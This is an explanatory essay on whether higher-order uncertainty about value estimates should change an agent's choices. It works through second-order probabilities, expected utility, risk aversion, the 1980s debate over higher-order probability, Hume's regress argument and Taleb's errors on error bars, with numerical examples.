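# Does Higher-Order Uncertainty About Value Estimates Change What an Agent Should Do?

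## What does it mean to be uncertain about one's own uncertainty?

Higher-order uncertainty is doubt about how probable something is, or about how large the error in an estimate is likely to be. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (Tavares, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% but is only 70% confident in that figure. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how agents should choose when they do not know what will happen, and partly to epistemology, which studies what they should believe. It also comes up in statistics and machine learning, where people want to know how far to trust a model's confidence estimates. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a program.

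The forecaster already expresses doubt about rain by putting the chance at 30%. It isn't obvious what the 70% adds, or how somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella should use it.

### Two options and three layers

A value estimate is a number that an agent assigns to how good an option is. An error bar is the stated size of the likely error in that number, usually a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about two thirds of the time. Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. It estimates that option A is worth 10, with an error bar of 1. It estimates that option B is worth 11, but is unsure whether the error bar is 2 or 8. B looks slightly better, but the agent knows less about it.

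The agent's uncertainty about B has three layers. The first is B's value, which might be 11, 9, or 20. The second is the error bar, which describes how far from 11 the value is likely to be. The third is the doubt about whether the error bar is 2 or 8. If the agent gives each size a probability of one half, it holds a second-order probability, which is a probability about another probability or about the size of an error. The spread of a second-order distribution is how widely it varies around its mean. Here the mean error bar is 5 and the spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 3. Option A has only the first two layers.

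The upper two layers are easy to confuse. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of predictions, distinguishes them with two cases. In the first, a forecaster is confident that a standard deviation is very large. In the second, a forecaster is very unsure of a mean, while the standard deviation is small and fixed. Only the second forecaster has much second-order doubt. Likewise, an agent that learned for certain that B's error bar was 8 would have no uncertainty left in the top layer, but its estimate of B would still be bad.

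More data may not eliminate second-order uncertainty either. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) defines a second-order model as a probability distribution over first-order models, each a candidate probabilistic description of the world. This definition covers an agent's beliefs both before and after it sees data. If an agent tests B's measurements and comes to think there is only a 20% chance that the error bar is 8, it still has a second-order distribution, but a narrower one.

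### Expected utility, and two meanings of "estimate"

The orthodox rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how much reason there is to bring an outcome about. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(option) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. With a utility of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, drug A has an expected utility of 90, while B and C each have 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100)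 = 0. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug, because expected utility depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into three parts: the utilities, the probabilities, and the instruction to combine them by averaging. Critics of the theory reject at least one of these. An outcome that is twice as good need not have twice the utility, so this report treats the 10 and the 11 in the running example as utilities. The average of B's possible values is then B's expected utility.

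Whether that average is 11 depends on where the 11 came from. A raw estimate is a value estimate as it comes from a measurement or a model, before the agent combines it with what it already knew. A considered expectation is the agent's average for an option's value after taking into account all its evidence and doubts, including doubts about the estimate. Suppose the 11 came from a quick survey, and the agent knows that options like B usually turn out to be worth about 6. Its considered expectation for B should then be below 11, by an amount that depends on how large the survey's error is likely to be. If instead 11 is what the agent expects after weighing all of this, the number already reflects doubt about the error bar. Two people could disagree about whether B's uncertain error bar should count against it because one means a raw 11 and the other a considered 11.

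We trust a thermometer's reading only as much as we think the thermometer is reliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an approach on which people should treat their own opinions the same way. *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst, 2018) gives the example of a writer who has arguments for a thesis but has trusted bad arguments before. The arguments support a confidence of 0.8 in the thesis if they are good and 0.4 if they are bad, and the writer should be 75% sure that they are good. The writer's confidence in the thesis should therefore be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, a little below the 0.8 that would be right if the writer had no doubts about the arguments.

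A value-uncertain agent, one that is unsure how good its options are, may be unsure of the facts or of the standard by which to judge them. A health ministry may not know how many lives a policy would save, or it may know every effect of the policy and still not know how to weigh animal suffering against human convenience. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) discusses a proposal to handle moral uncertainty just as expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts. Baker points out that this lets tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate a decision, a known problem with expected value theory. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* is more cautious and says it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality. The source of the uncertainty makes no difference to the error bars themselves. B's 2 or 8 could reflect a doubtful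 instrument or an unsettled moral question, and the formalism is the same for both. The difference matters only when an argument depends on it, for instance because two moral views do not measure value in a common unit.

### Three readings of a second-order probability

A second-order probability is a probability about a probability, and philosophers have had at least three different things in mind for the inner one.

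The probability one is uncertain about can be an objective chance, a feature of the world such as the bias of a die. In *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013, first presented at a 1987 workshop), Kyburg imagines someone betting on the tenth roll of a die that may be loaded. Each possible loading gives the six faces long-run frequencies that add up to 1, and the bettor has a degree of belief, or credence, in each loading. The bet pays on the tenth roll alone, so the bettor needs a credence about that roll. Kyburg gets it by averaging the frequencies across the loadings, weighting each by the credence in that loading.

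Not everybody believes in objective chances. *It's all in your head* (2026) holds that credences can describe all uncertainty, whether it comes from ignorance or from randomness, and cites a theorem of Bruno de Finetti as the link between credence and chance. Roughly, if the order of the rolls makes no difference to an agent's credences, however long the sequence, then those credences are the same as if the agent were unsure of a fixed chance. So a sceptic can use Kyburg's arithmetic without believing in objective chances. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, a reprint of work from the 1980s) leaves open whether the "true" probability is an objective one, an expert's, or the one that the agent will eventually reach with fuller knowledge.

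The inner probability can also be the agent's own credence. People don't always know what they believe or how strongly, and somebody might be 80% sure of being 60% sure that it will rain. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* sets out a principle for such cases, Synchronic Reflection: given that my credence in a claim is now x, my credence in that claim should be x. An agent with coherent credences and perfect knowledge of them satisfies this automatically. A doctor who realises that she has not slept for 36 hours seems to be an exception to the principle, because on learning how confident she is in her diagnosis, she should want to be less confident. It is also disputed whether rational agents must know their own minds. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even a gross failure to do so need not expose anyone to a sure loss (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens).

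Dorst's own subject is a third kind of doubt, about what one ought to believe. A pilot who is fairly confident that 10,000 feet is a safe altitude hears over the radio that there is a good chance of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgment. The pilot knows that their credence is 0.7 and that the rational credence, given everything including the radio message, is either 0.6 or 0.7. Dorst (2020) stresses in *Higher-Order Evidence* that a person can be rational, know exactly what their credences are, and still be unsure whether those credences are rational.

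Some philosophers deny that this last kind of doubt can ever be rational. On their view, which Dorst calls access internalism, evidence that supports a certain credence always supports certainty that this credence is the right one. Otherwise people could break a requirement they had no way of detecting, and it seems unfair to criticise them for that. Dorst replies with an example in which two judges have heard the same case, share the same standards of reasoning and have no other way to find out the truth. One learns that the other is less confident that the defendant is liable. If the first judge were already certain what the evidence supported, the colleague's opinion would be no reason to reconsider. It plainly is some reason, so the judge should not have been certain. An internalist can still insist that the judge ought to ignore the colleague, but that is hard to believe of anyone who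 has made mistakes before.

The choice of reading affects how an agent should calculate its credence. An agent unsure of a chance can average the possible chances, as Kyburg's bettor does, but an agent unsure of the rational credence cannot always average the possible rational credences. In another of Dorst's examples, you are 50–50 on whether you or Selena is the rational one, while Selena is 90% confident that she is. If you are in fact rational, the rational credence that Selena is the rational one is 0.5. Averaging the credences that you think might be rational gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which would move you away from the right answer. Averaging worked for the writer because 0.8 and 0.4 were what the arguments supported with all doubt about them removed, whereas Selena's 0.9 still includes some of her self-doubt.

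### Pearl's two coins

The statistician Leonard Savage took a more deflationary view. He noticed that people "feel sure" of some probabilities and not of others but, as Kyburg reports, thought the feeling useful only as a guide to which probabilities to revise. Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987) builds a whole account on that use.

Take an ordinary coin from somebody's pocket and a second coin that an unscrupulous gambler minted in a basement. For each, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. Pearl supposes that the gambler's coin is fair with probability 0.8, has a 0.6 chance of heads with probability 0.1, and has a 0.4 chance of heads with probability 0.1. The mean is

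0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5

and the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

0.8 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.1 × (−0.1)² = 0.002.

The ordinary coin might be loaded too, but that is so unlikely that an agent's distribution over its chance of heads is almost entirely concentrated at 0.5. An agent betting only on the next toss would treat the two coins alike.

Two estimates of a 50% chance of heads can differ in how easily they would move. Pearl calls the ways the coin might be loaded contingencies. On his account, being unsure of a probability means being aware of fairly likely contingencies that would change it substantially if they held. A causal model of the coin, which describes what affects what, is enough to work out both the 50% and its variance across contingencies. Kyburg had concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually to an ordinary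 joint distribution over hypotheses and outcomes. Pearl goes further and says that no separate distribution over probabilities is needed.

Option B fits the same pattern. Suppose its error bar depends on whether the instrument that measured it was working, and that B's possible values follow a bell curve centered on 11. If the instrument was working, the error bar is 2 and the probability that B is worth less than 10 is about 0.31. If it was not, the error bar is 8 and that probability is about 0.45. Being unsure about the error bar then means being unsure about an ordinary probability, because we do not know whether the instrument was working.

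The account needs a rule about what may serve as a contingency. De Finetti had warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any level of confidence. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Learning whether it rang would move the probability of heads to 1 or 0, but hearing that the bell exists makes nobody less sure that an ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Pearl counts an event's direct causes as contingencies, along with the direct causes of whatever the agent has already observed, but not the event's effects. The prospect of learning more does not count either. Suppose a patient at a referral clinic has a 10% probability of gastric cancer before a specialist asks any questions. If the patient refuses to answer, the specialist knows that no answer will change the 10%, but is no more confident in that figure, because the doubt comes from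 the different conditions the patient might have.

Pearl also excludes the coin's exact position and spin, although these are causes, because they are too fine-grained for ordinary talk about coins. A model that included all of Newtonian mechanics would give nearly certain predictions for each set of starting conditions and no confidence in the overall 50% probability. This is the least comfortable part of the account, since it makes confidence depend partly on how much detail the modeller chose to include.

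A football example illustrates the account. A fan thinks that the home team's chances depend on whether a star player is suspended (probability 0.6), whether the field is dry (0.7) and whether the players get a bonus (0.2). Depending on these factors, the probability of a win ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.078. The fan then hears that the player will not be suspended, and gets a weather report that favours a wet field by four to one. The mean rises to 0.556 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

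Tavares and colleagues later expressed Pearl's idea in modern probability theory, treating uncertainty about a probability as a conditional expectation, which gives the probability under each possible state of a chosen variable. Their version shows that someone has to choose the variable, and that the same model gives a different spread for each choice. For example, a climber deciding when to travel will want to know how expected rainfall varies with the season, while one deciding how tall a mountain to attempt will care more about how it varies with altitude.

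Pearl accepts a version of this. In a later variation of the example, the fan leaves town and asks a brother to phone if the team wins. No call comes, which is evidence of a loss. Then the fan realizes that the brother may have the number of the wrong hotel. Pearl chooses the numbers so that the average probability of a win stays the same, but the spread around it can become much wider only because the fan has thought of another thing that could have gone wrong. If the fan had never thought of the hotel, the spread in the model would have been narrower, even though the brother would have been just as likely to have the wrong phone number.

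## Why would an expected-utility maximiser ignore the spread in a single choice?

When Pearl's fan remembers the hotel, the spread grows but the average probability of a win stays the same, so a fan with money on the match would have no reason to change the bet. An agent maximising expected utility in a single choice needs only the average, because expected utility is linear in probability.

### Averaging twice is the same as averaging once

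A bettor is offered even money that the tenth roll of Kyburg's loaded die will be a two. The bettor thinks the die is equally likely to favour twos, so that they come up 70% of the time, or to disfavour them, so that they come up 10% of the time. If the stake is 1 and winnings count as utility, the bet is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if the die favours twos and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 if it disfavours them. The average is −0.2, so the bettor should decline. Averaging the probabilities first gives the same value, because the mean chance of a two is 0.4 and a bet with that chance of winning is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

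This is no accident of the numbers. Write qᵢ for the probability that the agent gives to candidate i (a loading of the die, say, or a size of error bar), pᵢ(w) for the probability of outcome w if that candidate is correct, and u(w) for the utility of w. The agent works out the expected utility under each candidate and then averages the results:

EU = Σᵢ qᵢ × [Σ_w pᵢ(w) × u(w)]

where Σ means "add up over all cases". Multiplying out gives a long sum of terms qᵢ × pᵢ(w) × u(w), and the order of addition makes no difference. If the agent groups the terms by outcome instead of by candidate, it gets

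EU = Σ_w [Σᵢ qᵢ × pᵢ(w)] × u(w)

The bracketed term is now the mean probability of outcome w, and the qᵢ appear nowhere else. If two second-order distributions have the same mean probabilities, each option therefore has the same expected utility under both, and the ranking of options is the same, however different the spreads are. In other words, expected utility is linear in probability. The regrouping also requires u(w) to be the same under every candidate, as it is when a two pays the bettor the same amount however the die is loaded.

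Kyburg argues that a rational agent has to use the mean as its probability for the outcome. Suppose the bettor put the chance of a two at 0.5 when thinking about the roll directly, but at 0.4 when averaging over the loadings. The bettor would then pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the die lands on two, and would sell the same ticket for a little over 40p after thinking about the loadings. Anyone who noticed could repeatedly sell the bettor the ticket and buy it back, making nearly 10p each time however the die landed.

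In the running example, option B has an estimated value of 11 and an error bar of either 2 or 8. If the estimate is a considered expectation, and is 11 whichever error bar is correct, then B's expected utility is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 11. Option A's is 10, so the agent should choose B, even if it becomes 99% sure that the error bar is 8.

Doubts about a probability can still have a large effect on a single choice, but only by changing the mean. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988), a decision analyst, discusses failures at nuclear power plants and insists on using the mean of the distribution, where some people had suggested the median. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a plant's chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, about eleven times as high, and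 nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the engineer thinks unlikely.

### Lotteries whose prizes are lottery tickets

One can picture a second-order probability as a two-stage lottery. The first stage selects a probability distribution, and the second selects an outcome from that distribution. Pearl points out that nobody could tell from a rational agent's bets on a single event whether the agent believed in this lottery or an equivalent single-stage one.

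Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, derives the equivalence from postulates about preference. He proves that preference among options with finitely many possible consequences depends only on the probability of each consequence, not on which events produce it. An agent who satisfies the postulates therefore values a lottery whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries by multiplying the probabilities along each path. A 50% chance of a ticket that has a 20% chance of winning £100 is equivalent to a 10% chance of £100.

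Savage also used this kind of reasoning against second-order probabilities, and credited the point to Max Woodbury. A distribution over an event's probability has a mean, and that mean plays the same role as a single probability. People had wanted the second layer to avoid relying on a single number, which seemed too precise.

Savage's most extreme example is a penny that somebody is convinced will either always fall heads or always fall tails. If they have no idea which, their probability of heads on the first toss is one half. Their distribution over the penny's chance of heads has the widest spread possible with that mean, because the chance must be either 0 or 1. Yet the trick penny is as good as a fair one for a bet on a single toss.

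### Risk aversion

One might think that this only works for agents who don't mind risk. Suppose that the 10 and the 11 are not utilities but thousands of pounds, and that each extra thousand is worth less to the agent than the one before. A simple formula for such an agent is u(x) = x − 0.02x², which is good enough for sums below about 25. Its average depends only on the mean m and the error bar σ of the sum, and equals m − 0.02 × (m² + σ²). The options then come out as follows:

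- Option A: 10 − 0.02 × (100 + 1) = 7.98
- Option B, if its error bar is 2: 11 − 0.02 × (121 + 4) = 8.5
- Option B, if its error bar is 8: 11 − 0.02 × (121 + 64) = 7.3

B's expected utility is the average of 8.5 and 7.3, which is 7.9, so this agent narrowly prefers A. It dislikes the wide range of sums B might yield, whether or not doubt about the error bar contributes to that range. Compare B with an option C that has a mean of 11 and a known variance of 34, the average of 4 and 64. C has no second-order uncertainty, but its expected utility is 11 − 0.02 × (121 + 34) = 7.9, the same as B's.

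The second layer does contribute to the range. B's mean error bar is 5 and the spread of that error bar is 3, so B's variance is 5² + 3² = 34. An agent that used only the mean error bar would get 11 − 0.02 × (121 + 25) = 8.08 and wrongly choose B. With a different utility function, the agent might also care about the shape of the distribution. B's distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve with the same variance, so C would have to match the whole curve for the agent to be indifferent between them.

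"Risk-averse" has another meaning that can cause confusion. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls an agent risk-neutral if it maximises average utility, which would include the cautious agent above. The notes show that when such an agent knows how its environment works, it needs only the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the possible states given what it has observed. An agent that is risk-averse in the notes' sense judges its options by something other than average utility, and may need a different summary of its uncertainty.

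### The dispute of the 1980s and 1990s

By the mid-1980s, artificial intelligence researchers had several rivals to probability theory. Many of these started from the observation that a single probability doesn't show how well anyone knows it. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) replied that all these rivals were unnecessary. Cheeseman proposed to judge any distinction between types of uncertainty by whether it changes what a system decides. A distribution over a probability fails that test, because decision analysis gives "exactly the same decision" with a single value as with the full distribution. He compared this to mechanics, where a point mass at the centre of gravity can often replace a complicated body. The comparison is also apt in a way he didn't mention, since how a body spins does depend on where its mass is.

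Cheeseman allowed an exception when more evidence is available, because the agent then also needs to know how far that evidence might move its probability. Suppose a black box is about to print a string of decimal digits, and somebody asks for the probability that the first is a 7. With no other information, the answer is 0.1. After 10,000 digits, a thousand of each in no noticeable order, the probability that the next is a 7 is still 0.1, but the standard deviation around it has shrunk from something large to about 0.003. If no more evidence is available, Cheeseman thought, the 0.1 is enough.

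Kyburg thought that a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every pair of a candidate and an outcome, could replace the two layers whether they were the same kind of probability or, as with the die, beliefs about frequencies. The same-kind case is less secure than he suggests, because Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, shows that an agent whose beliefs about its own beliefs obey the averaging rule cannot be in real doubt about what those beliefs are. This doesn't affect option B, where the doubt is about an instrument.

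In *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, a technical report from the Japanese laboratory ATR, Myers (1993) quotes both of them and argues that they were wrong in general. Myers imagines a program that interprets sentences by applying inference rules. It must commit to one rule set for 100 attempts, and it scores +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. One rule set is known to succeed half the time. Another succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time, and the program considers the two rates equally likely. Both rule sets have a mean success rate of 50%.

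Myers simulated 10,000 runs of each. The average score was zero for both, but scores clustered around zero with the known rule set and around +50 and −50 with the uncertain one. The standard deviation works out at 10 for the known set and about 51 for the uncertain one. If utility is linear in the score, the difference in spread doesn't matter. But suppose users abandon the program if it scores below −30. By the binomial formula, a score that low occurs in about one run in a thousand with the known rules and in almost half of runs with the uncertain ones.

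In cases like this, which Myers calls catastrophic outcomes, utility drops suddenly at some threshold and may not recover, as when a driver crossing a desert runs out of fuel. An agent that is doing well will tend to avoid uncertain probabilities. An agent that is already below the threshold but could get back above it will tend to seek them out, because it has little to lose.

Myers concedes that the mean is enough for a single trial, and also for repeated trials if nature draws a new probability each time. Myers's result depends on the same unknown probability applying to all 100 attempts. Howard had already stated the general rule that, if the order of the trials makes no difference, the probability of a given number of successes in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution of the unknown probability p, that is, the averages of p, p², up to pⁿ. One trial involves only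 the mean, but two also involve the average of p², which depends on the variance. For example, Savage's trick penny lands heads twice in a row with probability 0.5, while a fair penny does so with probability 0.25.

The second-order distribution can be collapsed, contrary to Myers's claim. The program can treat the whole run as one choice, work out the probability of each final score under a success rate of 75% and again under 25%, and average the two distributions. This gives an ordinary distribution over scores, which is all the program needs to maximise expected utility. It would be a mistake to average the success rates first and then treat the 100 attempts as independent. So Myers's example does not refute Kyburg, whose joint distribution keeps track of which success rate is the right one. But it does refute Cheeseman's claim that a single number is enough when no more evidence is available,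 because the program cannot switch rules mid-run and so could not use any evidence it got.

Neapolitan (1996), in *Is higher-order uncertainty needed?*, found that researchers mostly agreed on the calculations but disagreed on what to call them. He argued that people should keep to ordinary first-order beliefs, because restating these problems in those terms leaves the arithmetic unchanged. In Myers's case, "the success rate is 75%" would be one more proposition that the program is unsure of. *An introduction to issues in higher order uncertainty* (Lehner, Laskey and Dubois, 1996), the overview that opened the same journal issue, also traces many of the debates to disagreement about what "uncertainty" and "probability" mean.

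Some of the disagreement was substantive. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about probability*, separate doubt due to not knowing the underlying events, which fits the standard theory, from doubt due to people's inability to form precise judgments, which does not fit its axioms. Neapolitan's translation helps only with doubt about events. Mosleh and Bier also find that uncertainty about a probability can matter whenever the quantity an agent cares about is not linear in that probability. Baron (1987), in *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions*, gives a case where the probability itself is at stake. The law may require the chance of a nuclear accident to be below some figure. If an operator's best estimate is under the limit but missing information could push it over, the operator cannot guarantee compliance.

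### What the argument assumes

The reduction to the mean has five premises, and dropping any one of them gives the spread a different way to matter.

- The agent makes one choice, and does not face the same unknown probability again. Myers's program breaks this premise.
- It cannot learn anything first. If the agent could test B's instrument before choosing, it would want to know how likely the test was to change its mind.
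- Its estimates are already corrected. This fails if B's 11 is a raw estimate. Baron imagines two auditors judging whether a company will go bankrupt. One says 0.90 but admits that the reports she hasn't seen could change her mind substantially, while the other says 0.55 and expects to move only a little. A reader who combines them should end up closer to 0.55, so the second layer helps to determine the mean.
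- It has one probability function. An agent that cannot say how likely the error bar is to be 8 has no weights to average with. Savage mentions in a footnote that it is "tempting" to represent unsure opinions by a set of probability measures instead.
- It is indifferent to ambiguity. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* describes an agent that averages in this way as ambiguity neutral: it recognises that several models of the world might be right, but chooses as if it had only one. An ambiguity-averse agent may accept all the probabilities in a two-stage lottery and still refuse to treat it as equivalent to the one-stage version.

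## Does uncertainty about uncertainty go on for ever?

So far the agent has been unsure whether option B's error bar is 2 or 8, but certain that the two sizes are equally likely. It could doubt that too. Perhaps the probability that the error bar is 8 is really 0.3 or 0.7, and perhaps those figures aren't equally likely either. Savage thought that anyone who introduced second-order probabilities would find it very hard to avoid "an endless hierarchy" of them. If we need a second probability to show how far to trust the first, we seem to need a third for the second, and there is no more reason to stop at the second level than at any later one.

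Savage expected such a hierarchy to be hard to interpret and to make the theory less realistic. He had objected that averaging over two levels of uncertainty gives a single number again, and he thought the same objection would apply to infinitely many levels. The agent could average over two levels, then three, and so on, and Savage doubted that any usable theory could deny that these averages approach a limit.

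### Hume's long sum

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that endless doubts about our own judgment would reduce any belief to nothing. Suppose somebody adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. People make mistakes in long sums, so the answer is only probably right. The probability depends on how good the person is at arithmetic, but their opinion of their own skill may be mistaken, and so may their opinion of that opinion. Hume thought each new doubt weakened the original belief: "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum." He took this absurd result as evidence that belief comes from custom and feeling and not from reason alone, and didn't conclude that people should stop believing things.

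Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, a title that borrows the philosopher David Stove's verdict on the argument, trace the trouble to a missing term. Let A be the claim that the sum is right, B the claim that A is probably true, C the claim that B is probably true, and so on. Several well-known readers of Hume, including W. V. Quine, took him to be multiplying: the probability of A is the probability of A if B is true, times the probability of B, which is itself a product of the same kind. A long enough product of numbers like 0.9 gets as close to zero as you like. But A might be true even if B is false, so the correct formula is a sum:

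P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true.

Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, and that B depends on C in the same way, C on D, and so on. Somebody who is sure of B gives A a probability of 0.9. If they doubt B but are sure of C, then B has a probability of 0.9 and A has 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. If they also doubt C but are sure of D, the probability of A falls to 0.844. These two drops are 0.04 and 0.016, and each further drop is 0.4 times the one before. The probability of A therefore approaches 5/6, or about 0.833, rather than zero. This limit is the solution of p = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p).

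The influence of the remote doubts dwindles to nothing, whereas Hume thought the belief itself would. Multiplying the doubts together also fails to support scepticism. The Hume scholar David Owen observed that if the probability of A sank to zero, the probability that the sum was wrong would rise to 1, so doubting would have produced certainty. Extra levels can also raise a probability. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.8 if the claim above it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the person gives the topmost claim a probability of 0.5, the probability of A climbs towards 0.6 as the chain gets longer.

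Peijnenburg and Atkinson also reply in this way to Savage and to Nicholas Rescher, a more recent critic. They argue that the original claim can have a definite probability even if the hierarchy of probability statements is endless. They make an exception for cases where the conditional probabilities approach 1 quickly enough as the chain goes up, because distant claims then keep their influence and the probability may not settle.

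The proof answers Hume, but I think Savage could accept it. He had predicted that the limit would exist, and 5/6 is the sort of single number he had in mind. The limit also depends entirely on the conditional probabilities, which somebody has to supply, so one could continue the regress by asking how sure we are of the 0.9 and the 0.5. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that an infinite number of conditional probabilities could plausibly justify an unconditional one, but finds this consistent with foundationalism, the view that justification has to start from something that needs no further support.

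### Reasons to stop at the second level

One reply is that people can stop where they like. Halldén, in *Weight of Evidence*, accepts doubts about a probability but not doubts about those doubts, on the grounds that everyone is free to choose their premises and that certainty is relative to that choice. By itself this looks like giving up, since Savage complained that any stopping point would be arbitrary and Halldén more or less agrees. But the example of the sum gives him a better defence. Somebody who doubted B and took C for granted would arrive at 0.86, which is within 0.03 of the answer after infinitely many levels. If the influence of each level falls off that quickly, stopping early changes the answer little.

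Halldén also questions whether second-order judgments usually form a separate level above first-order ones. A surgeon tells a patient that mortality for an operation has been about 1%, then adds that techniques have improved lately, or that the local surgeon has never done one. The added remark draws on new information, so the patient should replace the 1% with a better figure rather than average the two. Halldén presents this as a failure of Savage's attempt to reduce the two levels to one. It seems more like ordinary updating on evidence, which Savage would have accepted. Either way there is no regress, because the patient ends up with a corrected probability and no further levels above it.

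Treating the two levels as different kinds of probability gives a firmer stopping point. Hansson (2009), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, imagines finding a coin among a dead cardsharp's belongings. It might always land tails (probability 0.25), be fair (0.5), or always land heads (0.25). As with Kyburg's die, the inner probabilities are chances and the outer ones are credences. Hansson argues that this reading is immune to the regress because the step from chance to credence can't be repeated. A credence about a chance is ordinary uncertainty about a fact, but to go up another level, the finder would have to be unsure about their own state of mind.

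Levi reaches a similar position for different reasons. He holds that credences are neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to assign them probabilities, but that a hypothesis about a probability distribution in the world can have a probability because it can be true. This view suits option B, where the doubt is about an instrument's accuracy. It is less useful to people who don't believe in objective chances, although they can use de Finetti's theorem to treat talk of an unknown chance as shorthand for credences about long sequences of tosses.

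Still, "my credence in rain is 0.6" is a claim about a person, and it may be false. Savage's official view was that people know their own probabilities, since they can find them by questioning themselves. He admitted that this was an idealisation. His postulates implied that he could determine his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he plainly couldn't.

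Roush takes failures of self-knowledge more seriously. A manager may sincerely think two candidates equally able while treating them as if one were better. Such mistakes need not lead to a sure loss if we generalise the usual principle that links the two orders of belief. An agent that follows the general version can use ordinary decision theory to manage the risk that it has misjudged itself. On this view a third level makes sense as a doubt about one's own psychology, and the manager can look for evidence about it as she would if she doubted an instrument. Such evidence will usually run out after a level or two.

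Gaifman defined a formal structure, called a higher-order probability space, that covers every level of uncertainty. It consists of a set of possible worlds, the agent's probabilities over them, and a rule that takes any event and any range of numbers and picks out the worlds where the event's "true" probability falls in that range. "The true probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4" is therefore an event, just as rain is. The agent can give it a probability, and it has a true probability too, so the levels can go up for ever within the same structure.

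A requirement of deference keeps them under control. Given what the true probabilities are, the agent's own should match them. In its strong form, this requirement makes the third level trivial. Let p be one possible set of true probabilities, and let E be the event that p is the right set. Given E, the agent is certain of E. Since its probabilities given E have to match p, p must also assign E a probability of 1. The true probabilities are therefore always certain that they are the true ones. That is reasonable for chances, or for an expert who is certain of her own probabilities. But it excludes by assumption somebody like Selena in Dorst's example, who is only 90% confident that she is the rational one. So Gaifman's spaces show that a hierarchy can be consistent and close after two levels, but they don't show that every rational agent's hierarchy must do so.

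### Errors in the error bar

Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, has argued that an error rate has an error of its own, which has another in turn. Option B already has one layer of this. An error bar of either 2 or 8 amounts to an error bar of 5 that may be off by 60% in either direction, and B's variance is 5² × (1 + 0.6²) = 34, as in the previous section. More generally, if an error bar is equally likely to be too small or too large by a proportion a, its average square grows by a factor of

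½ × (1 + a)² + ½ × (1 − a)² = 1 + a²

Now let the agent doubt the size of the error bar by a proportion a₁, add a further doubt of a₂ on top of that, and so on, with each doubt independent of the others. If σ is the error bar before any of these doubts, the variance after N levels is

σ² × (1 + a₁²) × (1 + a₂²) × … × (1 + a_N²)

If the error is 0.1 at every level, each level adds 1% to the variance. A hundred levels multiply the variance by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and a thousand multiply it by about 21,000. It grows without limit as levels are added. If the error starts at 0.1 and halves at each level, the factors are 1.01, 1.0025, 1.000625 and so on, and infinitely many levels add about 1.3% to the variance in total.

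The mean stays at 11 in either case, so if the 10 and the 11 are utilities, the agent should still choose B. The cautious agent in the previous section cared about the variance of a sum of money, and it already preferred A by a small margin. If it added the halving doubts to B's variance of 34, B's expected utility would fall from 7.90 to 7.89. If the doubts stayed at 0.1 instead of halving, B's expected utility would keep falling with each doubt the agent added.

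In the constant case, the typical error bar shrinks over 100 levels, although the variance nearly triples. An error bar that goes up by 10% at fifty levels and down by 10% at the other fifty ends up at (1.1 × 0.9)⁵⁰, or about 0.6 times its original size. The variance increases because of unlikely combinations of rises and falls that make the error bar very large, which also give the distribution fat tails.

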